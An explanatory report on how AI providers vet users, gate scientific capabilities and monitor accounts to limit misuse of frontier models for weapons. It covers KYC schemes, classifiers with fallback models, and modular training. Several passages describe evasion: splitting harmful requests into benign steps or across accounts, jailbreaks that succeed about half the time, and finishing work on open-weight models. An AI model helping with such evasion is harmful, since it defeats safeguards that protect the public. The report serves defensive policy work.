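# Vetting users and restricting access to frontier AI models' scientific capabilities

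## What are these defences, and why is checking each answer not enough?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Its provider is the company that runs it and decides who may use it and how, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Frontier models answer biology and chemistry questions well enough to help working scientists, and a person who wants to build a weapon can ask the same models questions. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* reports that several companies released models with heightened safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out, from their own tests, that the models would give meaningful help to novices developing biological weapons.

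The oldest of these safeguards screen requests and answers one at a time. Three further defences use information beyond the text. A provider can check who its users are (vetting), reserve some scientific abilities for users who pass the check (gating), and watch how each account uses the model over time (monitoring).

### What the models know, and who controls them

Much of the science at issue is dual-use, meaning that it serves both legitimate research and the making of weapons. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, gives the example of training data on pathogens, which let a model help with vaccines but could also help someone modify a dangerous pathogen. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) argues that abilities are dual-use too, since a system that can identify a harmful biological mechanism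 may also be able to identify a therapy.

A developer could try to keep this knowledge out of a model by filtering the training data. The Frontier Model Forum says that removing everything dual-use would make the model much less useful for medicine and security research, and that the model might still infer the missing pieces from the harmless material that remained. Developers therefore rely more on controls they apply after release.

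Those controls work only while the provider keeps control of the model. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model (the numbers it learned in training, also called parameters), so its maker cannot control how others use or alter it. Zhang (2026) points out in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that a company that keeps its weights private can update its filters, revoke access, monitor use or shut the system down. After an open release, a company can do none of these things and cannot take the release back.

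In late 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an assessment chaired by Yoshua Bengio, put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), an evaluator can judge a closed model as the provider runs it, with refusals and monitoring switched on, but should judge an open-weight model by the most that a well-resourced user could get out of it after further training.

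### Refusal training and classifiers

Refusal training teaches the model itself to decline dangerous requests. Developers train the model to imitate examples of refusals to such requests and examples of helpful, harmless answers. They also collect human preferences between pairs of answers and reward the model for producing the preferred kind. As the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) describes, the weakness is that this training changes the model's surface behaviour but not its underlying ability.

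So providers add a second layer, a classifier, which is a smaller automated system that judges whether a request or an answer falls in a restricted category. It typically produces a probability, and the provider sets the level that triggers a response. The response can be a refusal or a fallback, which means passing the flagged request to a less capable model. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes such classifiers as standard for frontier models, since refusal training alone does not prevent all misuse. However, running a second language model over every exchange takes time and computing power, so developers are looking at less demanding designs that read the frontier model's internal signals instead.

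A lower threshold lets fewer dangerous requests or users through, but it produces more false positives, meaning legitimate requests or users that the system wrongly flags as dangerous.

### Vetting, gating and monitoring

Vetting users borrows from a practice in finance called Know Your Customer (KYC), which means verifying a customer's identity and purpose before giving service, and checking afterwards that use fits that purpose. KYC began as a measure against money laundering and terrorist financing, according to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025). It appeals to AI providers because it ties use of the model to a real person or institution. The Frontier Model Forum expects the resulting accountability to deter some people from attempting misuse. It also notes that stolen identities can defeat the check, that the check raises privacy concerns, and that legitimate users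 who want to stay anonymous may lose access.

Capability gating means making some of a model's abilities available only to users who meet stated conditions. *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, sorts biology test questions by who should get an answer. A model should not answer some of them for anyone. It should always answer another 144, which are harmless, though a number of them touch on risky topics. A further 149 concern dual-use research, and a model should answer these for verified researchers but not for the general public. Without gating, a provider must either refuse these 149 questions to everyone or answer them for everyone.

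A trusted access programme lets vetted people or organisations use capabilities that a provider otherwise restricts. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* is the application page for one such programme. Organisations describe themselves and their intended use, and OpenAI decides whether to admit them.

Account-level monitoring means looking for signs of misuse across a user's whole activity, not just in single messages. According to the Frontier Model Forum, it can pick out someone who is systematically gathering dangerous information even when no individual prompt sets off a filter. It is hard to define a suspicious pattern without invading users' privacy or flagging ordinary research. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) classes monitoring as a tool for detection and escalation more than for direct risk reduction, because its value depends on a timely response,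 such as a human review or a restriction on the account.

KYC, gating and monitoring are each weaker alone. With KYC but no gating, a provider knows who its users are but gives them all the same capabilities. If it gates access without KYC, it has no sound basis for deciding whom to admit. Monitoring works better when the provider can compare a user's activity with what the user claimed to be doing. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) makes part of this case, arguing that controlling who gets a tool reduces illegitimate use and provides a foundation for overseeing how people use the tool afterwards.

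*Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) proposes combining three tiers of defence: research institutions vouch for their own scientists, software screens the outputs, and monitoring flags behaviour that does not fit the declared research. The proposal is for specialised protein design and structure prediction tools. It only partly applies to general chat models, which have far more users, many of them with no institution to vouch for them.

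These defences are also newer than the filters. In July 2025 the Frontier Model Forum found that the safety frameworks of all its member firms included refusal training and automated monitoring of inputs and outputs. But it listed identity checks for certain capabilities, and access based on a user's credentials, as experimental or proposed techniques.

### What a single message leaves out

Filters sometimes fail because someone tricks them. Models became better at resisting attacks during 2025, but in tests that the *International AI Safety Report* cites, sophisticated attackers still got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. Better engineering may lower that rate, but it would help much less with the separate problem that a single message contains little information.

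Students and attackers can ask the same question in the same words. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100,000 people send such a question and one of them means harm. Because the text is identical, even the most accurate classifier that reads only the message would give each sender the same one-in-100,000 chance of being the attacker. The provider can either refuse everyone, including the 99,999 people who mean no harm, or answer everyone, including the attacker. Only information from outside the message can help the provider tell them apart, such as who the sender is, what the sender said the work was for, or what else has come from the same account.

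Refusing everyone also carries risks. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* warns that broad suppression could impede medicine, public health and defensive research, and recommends controls on dangerous capabilities, users and actions over restrictions on whole fields. Feldman and colleagues argue that inspecting content is the wrong method for specialised biological tools. Nobody can yet reliably predict the biological function of a new design, so a screen that looks for known dangers will miss new ones. With these tools, it is uncertain whether the output is harmful, as well as what the user intends to do with it.

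Harmless answers can also add up to a harmful project. A large project consists of many small tasks, and a filter that checks each answer separately may correctly pass every one, even if it would have blocked the combined result. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that filters may miss a harmful request split into a series of benign-looking steps or spread across several accounts. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) includes test conversations of this kind. The assistant completes one small subtask after another until the pattern makes it clear enough that they serve a harmful purpose, such as fraud or unauthorised access. In a matching version of the conversation, the assistant refuses at that point. These cases are hard because no particular step is the obvious place to stop.

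A classifier that reads the whole conversation can detect signs of misuse that are missed by one that reads only the last message. But the user can start a new conversation, so the provider has to keep a history of the account and look at that too. If the user has several accounts, the provider needs a way to connect them, and verified identities would help. If the user has gone to several companies, no single provider has the whole record, and they would have to share what they know. This is roughly how filtering leads to monitoring and then to know-your-customer (KYC) checks.

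Another reason to monitor users as well as refuse requests comes from the Frontier Model Forum, which notes that an outright refusal may prompt a malicious user to vary the approach and make the misuse less visible. Monitoring could therefore complement refusals or, in some cases, replace them. The drawback of replacing them is that the user gets answers while the provider watches.

The last weakness of checking each answer is that an attacker may take answers that pass the filter and finish the work on an open-weight model that no provider supervises. Researchers reported in January 2026 that harmless-looking answers from a frontier model closed part of the gap in dangerous capability between it and an open-weight model, and that the effect shrank as the subject of the answers moved away from the dangerous one. They suggest that providers restrict scientific capabilities to vetted users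 or adopt KYC, and that developers of open-weight models test before release for uplift, which is how much better a person or model does at a task with an AI system's help than without it. They say neither strategy is perfect.

This is a problem for providers because an answer that is harmless to read can still help an attacker. But if the drop-off with distance holds up, gating would only need to cover the areas of science close to the danger to be useful.

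No access control works on a model that people have already downloaded. According to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, a summary of the 2026 International AI Safety Report, misuse of open-weight models is harder to prevent and to trace. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) identifies two current gaps among the companies that supply computing and model access: inconsistent customer verification and leakage through open-weight models. A provider can fix its own customer verification, but the leakage depends on what other developers release.

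### Who the adversaries are

The same model creates very different risks in the hands of a novice, a trained expert, a well-equipped organisation and a state programme. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, uses the image of a ladder. Everyone who wants to cause a particular harm starts with some rungs in place, such as expertise, money, equipment, materials or staff. A model can add rungs made of information, by explaining, planning or troubleshooting, but it cannot add a laboratory.

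Developers do not agree on which of these people they are guarding against. For a master's project at Tsinghua University, Zhang collected every description of a threat actor from the safety policies of twelve developers as they stood on 21 April 2026. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, Amazon's policy refers to "a non-subject matter expert". Microsoft's distinguishes experts with PhD-level education from medium-skilled actors. Anthropic's ranges from people with an undergraduate science degree to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", and the policies of Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia detail no actor at all. Terms such as "well-resourced" are mostly undefined. Zhang contrasts these descriptions with RAND's five tiers of attacker, which RAND drew up for the theft of model weights. The second-lowest tier is a single skilled individual with a few weeks and up to $10,000.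 It is much easier to test a defence against that person than against "a determined actor", which is G42's phrase.

The defences are all most likely to stop novices. Novices need nearly everything explained, so they must ask many questions, and they will often ask them bluntly because it takes expertise to know which questions sound innocent. Refusal training and classifiers should catch a fair share of these questions. Asking so many also leaves more evidence for account-level monitoring to detect, and gating excludes people who can show neither an institutional affiliation nor a research purpose. How much benefit comes from stopping novices is less certain, because the uplift measured in novices so far has been in written plans, not laboratory work.

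A trained individual needs fewer answers than an untrained one, and each may look like routine work, so message filters do little to stop them. KYC and gating would still stop a trained person who cannot show a legitimate affiliation, but a scientist with a real post and project would pass without lying. The Frontier Model Forum observes, about staff at high-security laboratories, that vetting may not reliably predict future malicious intent, and there is no reason to expect an online application form to do better. The remaining defences against such a scientist are deterrence, because the provider knows the person's name, and monitoring that compares their activity with their declared purpose.

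An organised group can split the questions among its members so that no single account looks odd. Providers face the same problem with large-scale distillation (training one model on the outputs of another) through fake accounts, where one customer is behind many accounts. KYC plausibly helps most against such a group, because it makes each extra account more expensive and gives the provider information for linking accounts. Monitoring then has to work across accounts. A group with money and technical skill is also well placed to switch to an open-weight model, where these defences don't apply.

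A state-backed team already employs experts, owns laboratories and can supply applicants whose credentials are real because the state issued them. Some providers block users in countries under sanctions, but people can disguise their location, and the Frontier Model Forum concedes that sanctions lists often do not match the actual threats. Gating might still deny the team any help a frontier model offers beyond what its own scientists and models can do. That help could matter more than it once did. Zhang reports that in February 2026 Anthropic said it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. Even so, vetting and monitoring seem more likely to delay a state-backed team and provide evidence than to stop it.

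### An illustration

Someone might ask a model how much a medium-sized oil painting weighs without its frame. Art students building shipping crates ask this, as do insurers and museum registrars. There is no reason for a classifier to block the question.

Suppose the account that asked about the weight of a painting has also asked, over the past two weeks, when museum guards usually change shifts and how a private seller manages without proof of ownership. Account-level monitoring would show the three questions together. If the account belongs to a registrar whom the provider has vetted, and who gave an upcoming loan exhibition as the purpose, the first two questions have an innocent explanation and the third is worth a polite enquiry. If the provider doesn't know who holds the account, it might want to look into the questions sooner. But if each question had come from a separate account,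 or if the asker had put the last two to a model on a home computer, the first account's history would have shown only the question about the painting's weight.

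## How can a provider establish who a user is and what the access is for?

To vet the museum registrar, a provider would have to confirm that the person is who they claim to be, that the museum employs them, and that the loan exhibition is real. Banks have checked customers' identities for decades, and AI researchers have borrowed heavily from their methods. The checks on employment and purpose are harder to borrow, because a bank doesn't usually need an employer to vouch for a customer and can judge purpose partly by watching where the money goes.

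### The banking model and its first uses in AI

US law requires banks to identify their customers, assess risks, look harder at riskier customers, find out who really owns a corporate customer, monitor accounts and report suspicious activity to the government. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed similar duties for companies that rent out computing power. These companies would check who is training powerful models, not who uses the models afterwards. The checks would apply only above a threshold, which Egan and Heim suggested setting at the amount of computation used to train models like GPT-4. In 2023 that would have covered a handful of models. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* revived the idea in 2025 and added that cloud companies would log each verified user's activity and refuse large amounts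 of computing power to anyone unverified.

A check on computing power would miss most biological design tools, which are models trained on biological data that help design proteins or other biological agents. In *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools*, Moulange, Alexanian and colleagues (2023) estimated that RoseTTAFold, a popular protein-folding model, would cost about $10,000 to train. They listed 25 measures against misuse of such tools and chose KYC as one of the seven most promising, pairing it with structured access, in which the model stays on the developer's servers and only authenticated users can reach it. But they gave KYC only one paragraph and described their proposals as theoretical and in need of testing.

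*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) suggests that a developer could review both the intended use and the user. The developer would first study the threats, weigh benefits against drawbacks, and write a policy on which uses justify access to dual-use capabilities. Applicants would submit a statement of intended use, which the developer would compare with the policy. The review of the user would cover identity and trustworthiness, and could include a search of the person's past queries. After granting access, the developer would keep checking that the user's queries fit the statement. The paper does not present these steps as a description of Google's practice.

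### The procedure, step by step

The process starts with proof of identity. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on AI agents, cites a rule that requires US banks to have procedures for forming a "reasonable belief" that they know each customer's true identity. For an individual, this usually means checking a government document. When Anthropic verifies a user's identity, it asks for an original passport, driving licence or national identity card, and sometimes a live selfie. It does not accept student cards or employee badges, so the identity document does not show whether the user is a scientist. Companies have to provide more, and Egan and Heim's list includes proof of incorporation, a tax number, the names of directors, and details of every beneficial owner, meaning anyone who exercises substantial control over the company or owns at least 25 percent of it.

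The provider then checks the names against sanctions and exclusion lists. Banks already do this, and the same lists work for scientists. Feldman and colleagues would use the US Treasury's list of sanctioned people and organisations, the State Department's list of foreign terrorist organisations and the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts exports to named organisations. They would also exclude anyone convicted under biological weapons laws. Anthropic's AI for Science programme similarly excludes anyone whom US law or export controls bar from taking part. List checks are quick and need little judgement, but they catch only people whom a government already knows about.

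The procedure differs most from banking in requiring proof of affiliation. The nearest precedent comes from companies that make DNA to order. Shah and colleagues note that US guidance recommends these companies verify that a customer is "a legitimate member of the scientific community". An easy way to do this is to require an institutional email address, as the influenza genome database GISAID does, but this is weak evidence because universities also give addresses to undergraduates and office staff. NTI also gives the example of AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein structures. Anyone can use a version of it online, but only people who demonstrate an academic or other non-commercial affiliation can download the weights. According to *BioTIER* (2026), neighbouring fields already verify users by their institution, but nobody has deployed such checks systematically for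 AI biosecurity.

A provider can ask users to state their intended use, but the statement is hard to verify. Shah and colleagues compare it to the protocols that scientists submit to their institutions for approval before dual-use research. Trusted research environments, which are secure computing facilities for sensitive data, also assess the person and the project separately. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) recommends them for the most hazardous biological data, with strict checks on users' credentials and continuous monitoring. Egan and Heim warned that cloud companies would struggle to verify customers' stated plans, because some of these companies make it technically impossible to see their customers' data. They suggested looking at indirect signs, such as how many hours the chips run and how the customer connects them. A company that runs a frontier model can check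 more easily, because it can usually read the prompts unless it has agreed not to keep them. Anyone can write a plausible research purpose, so the statement is most useful after the company grants access, when it can compare what the user does with what they said they would do.

Banks make stricter checks on customers who pose a higher risk, for example because of ties to certain countries. They may demand a full list of owners, search the news for signs of crime and review past transactions. Proposals for vetting scientists mostly base the strictness of checks on the risk of the capability instead. CEPI, a coalition that funds vaccine development, plans to require stricter verification for users who want higher-risk tools and data on its pandemic preparedness platform. NTI would also consider the form of access, with easier terms for tools that stay on the developer's servers than for those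 users can download. For cyber defence, *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) suggests background checks on named staff and, for the riskiest models, access only from secured terminals inside controlled facilities.

Checks also go out of date. Banks watch for changes in account ownership and abrupt rises in activity. *Asymmetry by Design* proposes revalidating users regularly, or granting access only until they finish a particular task. Renewal matters more for scientists than for bank customers, because a scientist's reason for access may be a research contract that ends after two years, whereas a person's identity lasts a lifetime.

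The last step is withdrawing access. A provider can close an account, as a bank can, but the law also requires a bank to report suspicious activity to the US government, and the Treasury's financial crime unit can investigate. When banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, some customers split their transactions to stay under the limit, and the United States made such splitting a crime. A scientist who spreads questions over several accounts may break a provider's terms of service, but the provider's own penalty is a ban.

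### Know Your Scientist

Feldman, Feldman and Anton criticized earlier proposals for verifying users as single-sentence recommendations. That is slightly unfair to the DeepMind paper, but *Know Your Scientist* explains who would do what in much more detail. Scientists would apply through their own institution rather than to the company that hosts the tool. The institution would confirm the applicant's identity and role, examine the proposed use, check the exclusion lists and vouch for the applicant. The host would keep a list of institutions whose endorsement it accepts.

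"Institution" covers universities, government laboratories, non-profit institutes, hospital research centres and corporate research divisions. Each host decides which ones to trust. It might look for a biosafety committee, federally funded research (which brings oversight), a good compliance record or an existing relationship with the host. The requirements rise with the risk of the tool. A host might ask for little before giving access to a small protein model, but open a model that can design whole genomes only to institutions with proven oversight.

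People without an affiliation need a sponsor. An institution can apply on behalf of a visiting scholar, a collaborator or an independent researcher if it vets the person and the project and takes responsibility for continuing oversight. If the person misuses the tool, the sponsor's standing suffers too. Feldman and colleagues treat an institution's refusal to sponsor someone as a further sign of risk. This seems too strong. A university may refuse only because it has nothing to gain and nobody free to do the vetting.

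Once the scientist has access, the host uses software to compare each sequence the tool generates with known pathogens and hazardous functions. A match leads to questions rather than an automatic ban. In one of the paper's examples, a researcher developing influenza vaccines generates sequences that resemble viral proteins. The system flags them, a reviewer sees that the declared project explains them, and the work continues. The same sequences would lead to a more serious review if the researcher had declared a project on mitochondrial genomes.

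The host also compares each user's behaviour over weeks and months with the declared purpose. When repeated flags, unexpected access patterns and other mismatches add up past a threshold, a person reviews the case. Software never suspends anyone on its own. The main penalty is loss of access, and an institution that keeps vouching for problematic users can lose access for all its staff. Platforms would also share their exclusion lists, if they can agree to, to stop banned users from moving to a competitor.

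In their preprint, Feldman and colleagues presented the three tiers as a shift from inspecting content to verifying users. In the journal version, published in April 2026, they describe the tiers as a supplement to content inspection. The later description fits better because one of the tiers screens content.

### Is the friction small, and is the law sufficient?

Feldman and colleagues expect vetting to cause little friction because scientists already obtain approvals for laboratory work, grants and protocols. One more request to the institution should add little, and most people would then work without interruption. They also point out that banks check every customer and still process enormous numbers of payments. Both arguments rely on analogy rather than measurement. Evidence from practice was still scarce in early 2026, when Yassif, of NTI, said the organisation planned to develop a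 platform to demonstrate managed access.

The burden would probably fall unevenly. A scientist who designs enzymes for detergents may never trigger a flag, while one who works on viral vaccines would trigger them often, and the host could freeze their results each time. How much that matters depends on whether a review takes an hour or a month, and Feldman and colleagues leave review times and appeals to each host. Institutions would also have new work, which a small institute may be less able to absorb than a large university with a compliance office. The banking comparison also leaves out what the checks cost. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial institutions in the United States spent $40.7 billion on financial crime compliance in 2022. Bank customers may notice little friction partly because banks spend so much.

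Feldman and colleagues make this claim only for specialised tools, and they see little reason for people outside research institutions to have independent access to those that could design pandemic agents. The argument doesn't extend to a whole frontier model, but it might extend to a restricted part of one if only people who wanted that part had to apply for access.

According to the preprint, hosts can adopt the framework immediately, without new legislation. That is right about getting started, because a host can write these conditions into its terms of service. There is already a small example of vouching in Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*, under which the head of an academic or non-profit laboratory can, once verified, add researchers to the lab's plan.

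However, the precedents in *Know Your Scientist* depend on law. The most important is the Federal Select Agent Program, which governs who in the United States may work with certain dangerous pathogens and toxins. Laboratories control daily access, but federal law determines which agents are covered and who is barred from handling them, and the Department of Justice assesses the security risk of individuals. A university that vouched for a user of an AI tool would have no such assessment to rely on. Banks' compliance also depended on enforcement. Egan and Heim recount that regulators did not enforce the reporting rules between 1972 and 1985, and that few banks complied until the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty.

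A voluntary scheme also leaves out hosts and developers who don't join. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, regulators still have no binding verification regime for access to models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which 23 percent of the highest-performing biological AI tools had high potential for misuse. Of those, 61.5 percent were fully open source, so KYC cannot cover them.

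Feldman and colleagues suggest that agencies that fund research could make institutional vetting a condition of their grants, probably without new legislation. For the riskiest tools, they say, the government could vet individual researchers itself, which would take dedicated money and staff. A first version of vetting therefore seems possible without a new law, but a purely voluntary one seems unlikely to stop people from going to a host that vets users less strictly.

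### Three applicants for the same access

Suppose a university postdoc, an independent researcher and the founder of a three-month-old company all ask a provider for access to the same restricted biology capability. All three say, truthfully, that they want to work on a vaccine for a cattle disease.

| What the provider checks | Postdoc | Independent researcher | New company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Passport | Passport | Founder's passport, incorporation papers, tax number, list of owners |
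| Exclusion lists | No match | No match | No match for the company, founder or owners |
| Affiliation | University account, supervisor, biosafety committee | None at present; past publications | The company itself |
| Purpose | Grant award, approved protocol | Own written statement | Business plan, laboratory lease |
| Who else answers for misuse | The university | Nobody, without a sponsor | Perhaps investors |

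Identity documents and exclusion lists do not distinguish between the three. The postdoc has an advantage because other people created the best evidence, for purposes unrelated to the application. A funder approved the grant and a committee approved the protocol before the postdoc thought of applying to the provider. These records are much harder to invent than a paragraph about one's plans.

The independent researcher may be the most experienced of the three, perhaps a retired professor. *Know Your Scientist* would require this person to find a sponsor. A former department might agree, but it would take on work and risk for somebody else's project. NTI wants criteria that let anyone with a legitimate use obtain access, even in unusual circumstances. To meet that aim, a provider would need another route, such as references from scientists it has already verified.

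The company can supply the most documents, but they mainly show that it exists and who owns it. *Know Your Scientist* counts corporate research divisions as institutions, so the company could vouch for its own founder, which would be worthless. A sensible provider would look for evidence from outsiders, such as investors who have examined the science or a landlord who requires biosafety procedures. It could also grant the company access for this one project and review the case when the project ends.

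Two years later the postdoc's contract runs out. If the university informs the provider, the postdoc loses access and has to apply again as an independent researcher, even though their knowledge and intentions haven't changed. If the university forgets to inform the provider, the postdoc keeps access with no institution vouching for them.

### What verification cannot establish

If one of the three applicants had been lying about the vaccine, the identity and list checks would not have revealed which one. A passport establishes who is responsible for an account but is no evidence of good intent. Feldman and colleagues accept that no access control system fully solves the problem of a malicious person who holds a legitimate position.

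The university's endorsement would help only if the university had looked closely. Universities hire people mainly for their scientific ability, and a committee that reviews laboratory experiments may never see what a researcher asks a model. Feldman and colleagues acknowledge this gap, which is why they have the host monitor use. Universities also have little incentive to be careful, because they want their scientists to have the best tools and face consequences for careless vouching only if the misuse is discovered. Even then, a host may hesitate to cut off thousands of innocent researchers because of one colleague, so the threat of losing access is probably least credible against the largest institutions.

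A state could go further and set up a front institution to vouch for its own people. Feldman and colleagues concede that KYC is not a complete defence against this, but they are somewhat encouraged by finance, where investigators have found ways to work out who is behind complicated ownership structures. Egan and Heim, however, report that shell companies have made enforcement difficult for the US Treasury.

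Verification checks the person who applied for access, but a colleague who shares the password or a thief who stole it may be the one using the account. Shah and colleagues suggest watching for connections from high-risk countries, changes in account ownership and heavier use than expected. Each also has innocent explanations, such as a conference abroad or a deadline.

Providers also have to decide how precise a declared purpose should be. "Vaccine research" would cover most of what an honest vaccine researcher might ask, but also many requests a dishonest one might make. A statement that named the disease, the method and the expected results would give the provider much more to compare requests against. But research changes direction when experiments fail, and every change would look like a departure from the declared purpose until the scientist updated the statement and someone at the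 provider read it.

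## How can scientific capabilities be divided into levels of access?

Once a provider has approved the postdoc working on a cattle vaccine, it needs a way to give the postdoc capabilities that it withholds from everyone else. It can put a barrier around a finished model, or it can train the model so that the restricted knowledge is stored separately. Barriers are cheaper, and Anthropic has built one for its most capable models.

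### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) states that Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights. Anyone can use Fable, while Mythos is for vetted people and organisations and has more permissive safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. The difference in access therefore comes entirely from software around the model.

Fable uses classifiers to detect requests in restricted areas. When a classifier flags a request, a less capable model from Anthropic's Opus series answers it instead. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) described this arrangement in June, at the launch of the previous version, Fable 5, when Opus 4.8 answered the flagged biology requests. By August, the newer Opus 5 was answering them, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

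Anthropic wrote rules on which content to restrict, produced training examples from them, and trained the biology classifier on those examples. Clearly harmful requests and dual-use requests both trigger the fallback. The classifier also catches requests that are very likely harmless but close to dual-use ones, a band Anthropic calls a safety margin.

Suppose a patient asks Fable what a low iron value on a blood test means. When Fable 5 launched, Opus would probably have answered, because Anthropic had deliberately blocked almost all biology queries from reaching Fable. Since the August update, the classifier should let questions about lab results through, so Fable answers. If the classifier flags the question by mistake, Opus 5 answers instead, and for a question like this its answer is probably almost as good.

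A vaccine researcher who asks Fable to design a protein will get Opus 5, as will someone who sends the same request with bad intentions, because virology and molecular design still trigger the fallback. A researcher who has been admitted to Mythos gets the full model. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that Mythos 5.1, working with open-source design tools, produced proteins that bound to their targets nearly 50 percent of the time across 12 targets, compared with the 10 to 15 percent typical in the field. This gives some idea of how useful full access is, but it compares Mythos with typical practice, not with Opus 5, so it doesn't show how much the researcher loses through the fallback.

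If someone sends Fable a plainly prohibited request, the classifier should detect it and pass it to Opus 5. Classifiers should block it there too, because Anthropic also runs them on earlier models that it treats as able to help people with basic technical training make known weapons. A Mythos account shouldn't help the sender either, because the programme for life scientists adapts some safeguards to professional research and leaves the others in place.

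The fallback withholds only the difference in ability between Fable and Opus, which varies by task. On a test of virology questions that include images, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 and Opus 5 scored 0.55. On Terminal-Bench-Science, which tests longer research tasks across the sciences, Anthropic reports 52.6 percent for Fable 5.1 and 29.0 percent for Opus 5. The fallback therefore seems to withhold little factual knowledge but a good deal of practical research ability. Even this may overstate the protection against weapons work, because Anthropic called Mythos 5.1's gains over Opus 5 modest when assessing whether it could replace the rare experts needed to develop novel weapons.

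This design takes few resources to build, because the provider trains one model and can move the boundary later by retraining only the classifier. Anthropic says that waiting for more precise safeguards would have delayed Fable 5's general release by weeks or months. The current safeguards seem to reduce performance even outside biology. On the coding test Terminal-Bench 4.0, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9 percent and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8 percent. Since the weights are identical, the safeguards presumably explain most of the difference. They also make the model hard to evaluate. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that independent testers of Fable 5 couldn't readily tell which model they were getting.

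The main weakness is that the model everyone uses still has the restricted ability. Anyone who gets a request past the classifiers receives the full model's help, and someone who stole the weights could run the model without them.

### Leaving the knowledge out of the general model

An attacker who tricks a classifier gains much less if the model behind it never learned the subject. The AI safety organisation Redwood Research proposed such a design in *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, when GPT-4 and Claude 2 were the current models. The developer removes biology texts, particularly those on virology and synthetic biology, from the training data and checks that the resulting model is weak in biology. The general public uses this model.

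The developer then trains a copy on the removed texts and offers it as a separate service. Customers must pass a KYC check, such as submitting a passport, and pay perhaps five times the normal price. The higher price discourages people from using the service when the general model would do, and it pays for closer supervision. Several automated monitors rate each exchange, and biology experts read the most suspicious ones, perhaps 1 percent. Under Redwood Research's proposal, the developer would permanently ban a user caught seeking help with bioterrorism and refer them to the FBI. Redwood also suggested sending moderately suspicious queries to a weaker model, much as Anthropic's fallback now does.

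This approach is attractive because the provider can concentrate its checks on a small service. Experts could not feasibly read 1 percent of all the conversations on a popular chatbot, but paying them to read 1 percent of a few thousand biologists' conversations might be affordable.

The general model loses knowledge of biology under this approach. A narrow filter might leave it able to explain a patient's blood test, but filters are imprecise. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud et al., 2025) cites a classifier that finds 98 percent of hazardous biology texts, but only 44 percent of what it flags is hazardous. Using it would remove over 8 percent of the training data. The scientists' copy may also be weaker in biology, because there is evidence that adding a subject after the main training works less well than including it from the start.

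Some hazardous texts will get through the filter. Users can also supply missing information in their prompts, which limits any method that works by removing knowledge. If a criminal gains access to the biology service, the filtered general model offers no protection, and only the monitors can catch misuse.

### A separate model for scientists

A provider can also leave its general model unchanged and build a stronger one for approved scientists. OpenAI has done this with GPT-Rosalind, a model for life-science research. OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT-Rosalind* describes a version that has the coding and tool-use abilities of GPT-5.5 and is available to eligible organisations through a trusted access programme.

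Keeping a specialised model separate from the general one protects its extra ability. A user who defeats the general model's safeguards still can't reach GPT-Rosalind, whereas defeating Fable's classifier gives access to Mythos. The provider can also set the specialised model's safeguards to suit people who work on viruses every day, without considering what the general public could do under the same settings.

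However, to offer a dedicated science model, the provider has to train, test and run another model, possibly for few customers. Restricting access to it also becomes less useful as general models improve. If next year's general model is as good at biology as this year's specialised one, everyone will have the capabilities once reserved for scientists, unless the provider also restricts the general model. A dedicated science model therefore works better as an addition to safeguards on the general model than as a replacement for them.

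### Knowledge in removable modules

Separate models become impractical when users need different combinations of abilities. A virologist may need virology but not cybersecurity, and a nuclear engineer may need neither. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) note that a developer filtering the training data would have to train a separate model for each combination. They propose instead using a method called gradient routing to train one model with parts that can be switched off.

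Gradient routing changes one step in the way models learn. During training, a language model predicts each next word in a text. The training software measures the error, known as the loss, and calculates how a small change in each of the model's parameters would affect it. Together, these values form the gradient. The software then adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the loss. Because each text changes parameters throughout the network, knowledge of virology becomes mixed with everything else and is very hard to remove afterwards.

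With gradient routing, a method introduced in *Gradient Routing*, the developer reserves some of the model's parameters for virology. When the model trains on a text labelled as virology, a mask sets the gradient to zero for all the shared parameters, so the text changes only the reserved ones. Other texts can change both. After training, the developer can set the reserved parameters to zero. The model then loses most of its knowledge of virology and keeps most of the rest.

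*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposes using such modules both to store knowledge and to detect when the model uses it. The model would learn to activate its virology module whenever an answer required advanced virology. An external system would detect the activation, check whether the user had the right credentials, and stop the answer if not. Everyday questions would need no verification, while high-risk subjects would require confirmation from the user's institution. In borderline cases, the answer would continue, but the provider would log it for review.

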